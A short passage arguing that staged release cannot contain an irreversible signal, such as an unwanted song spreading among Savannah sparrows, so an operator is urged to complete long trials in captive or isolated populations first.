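Staged release works only if the operator can stop the harm by withdrawing the system. It would have done little to stop an unwanted song from spreading among the Savannah sparrows. When a signal could spread or cause permanent harm, the operator should first finish the long trial in a captive or isolated population, no matter how many updates it has to postpone.
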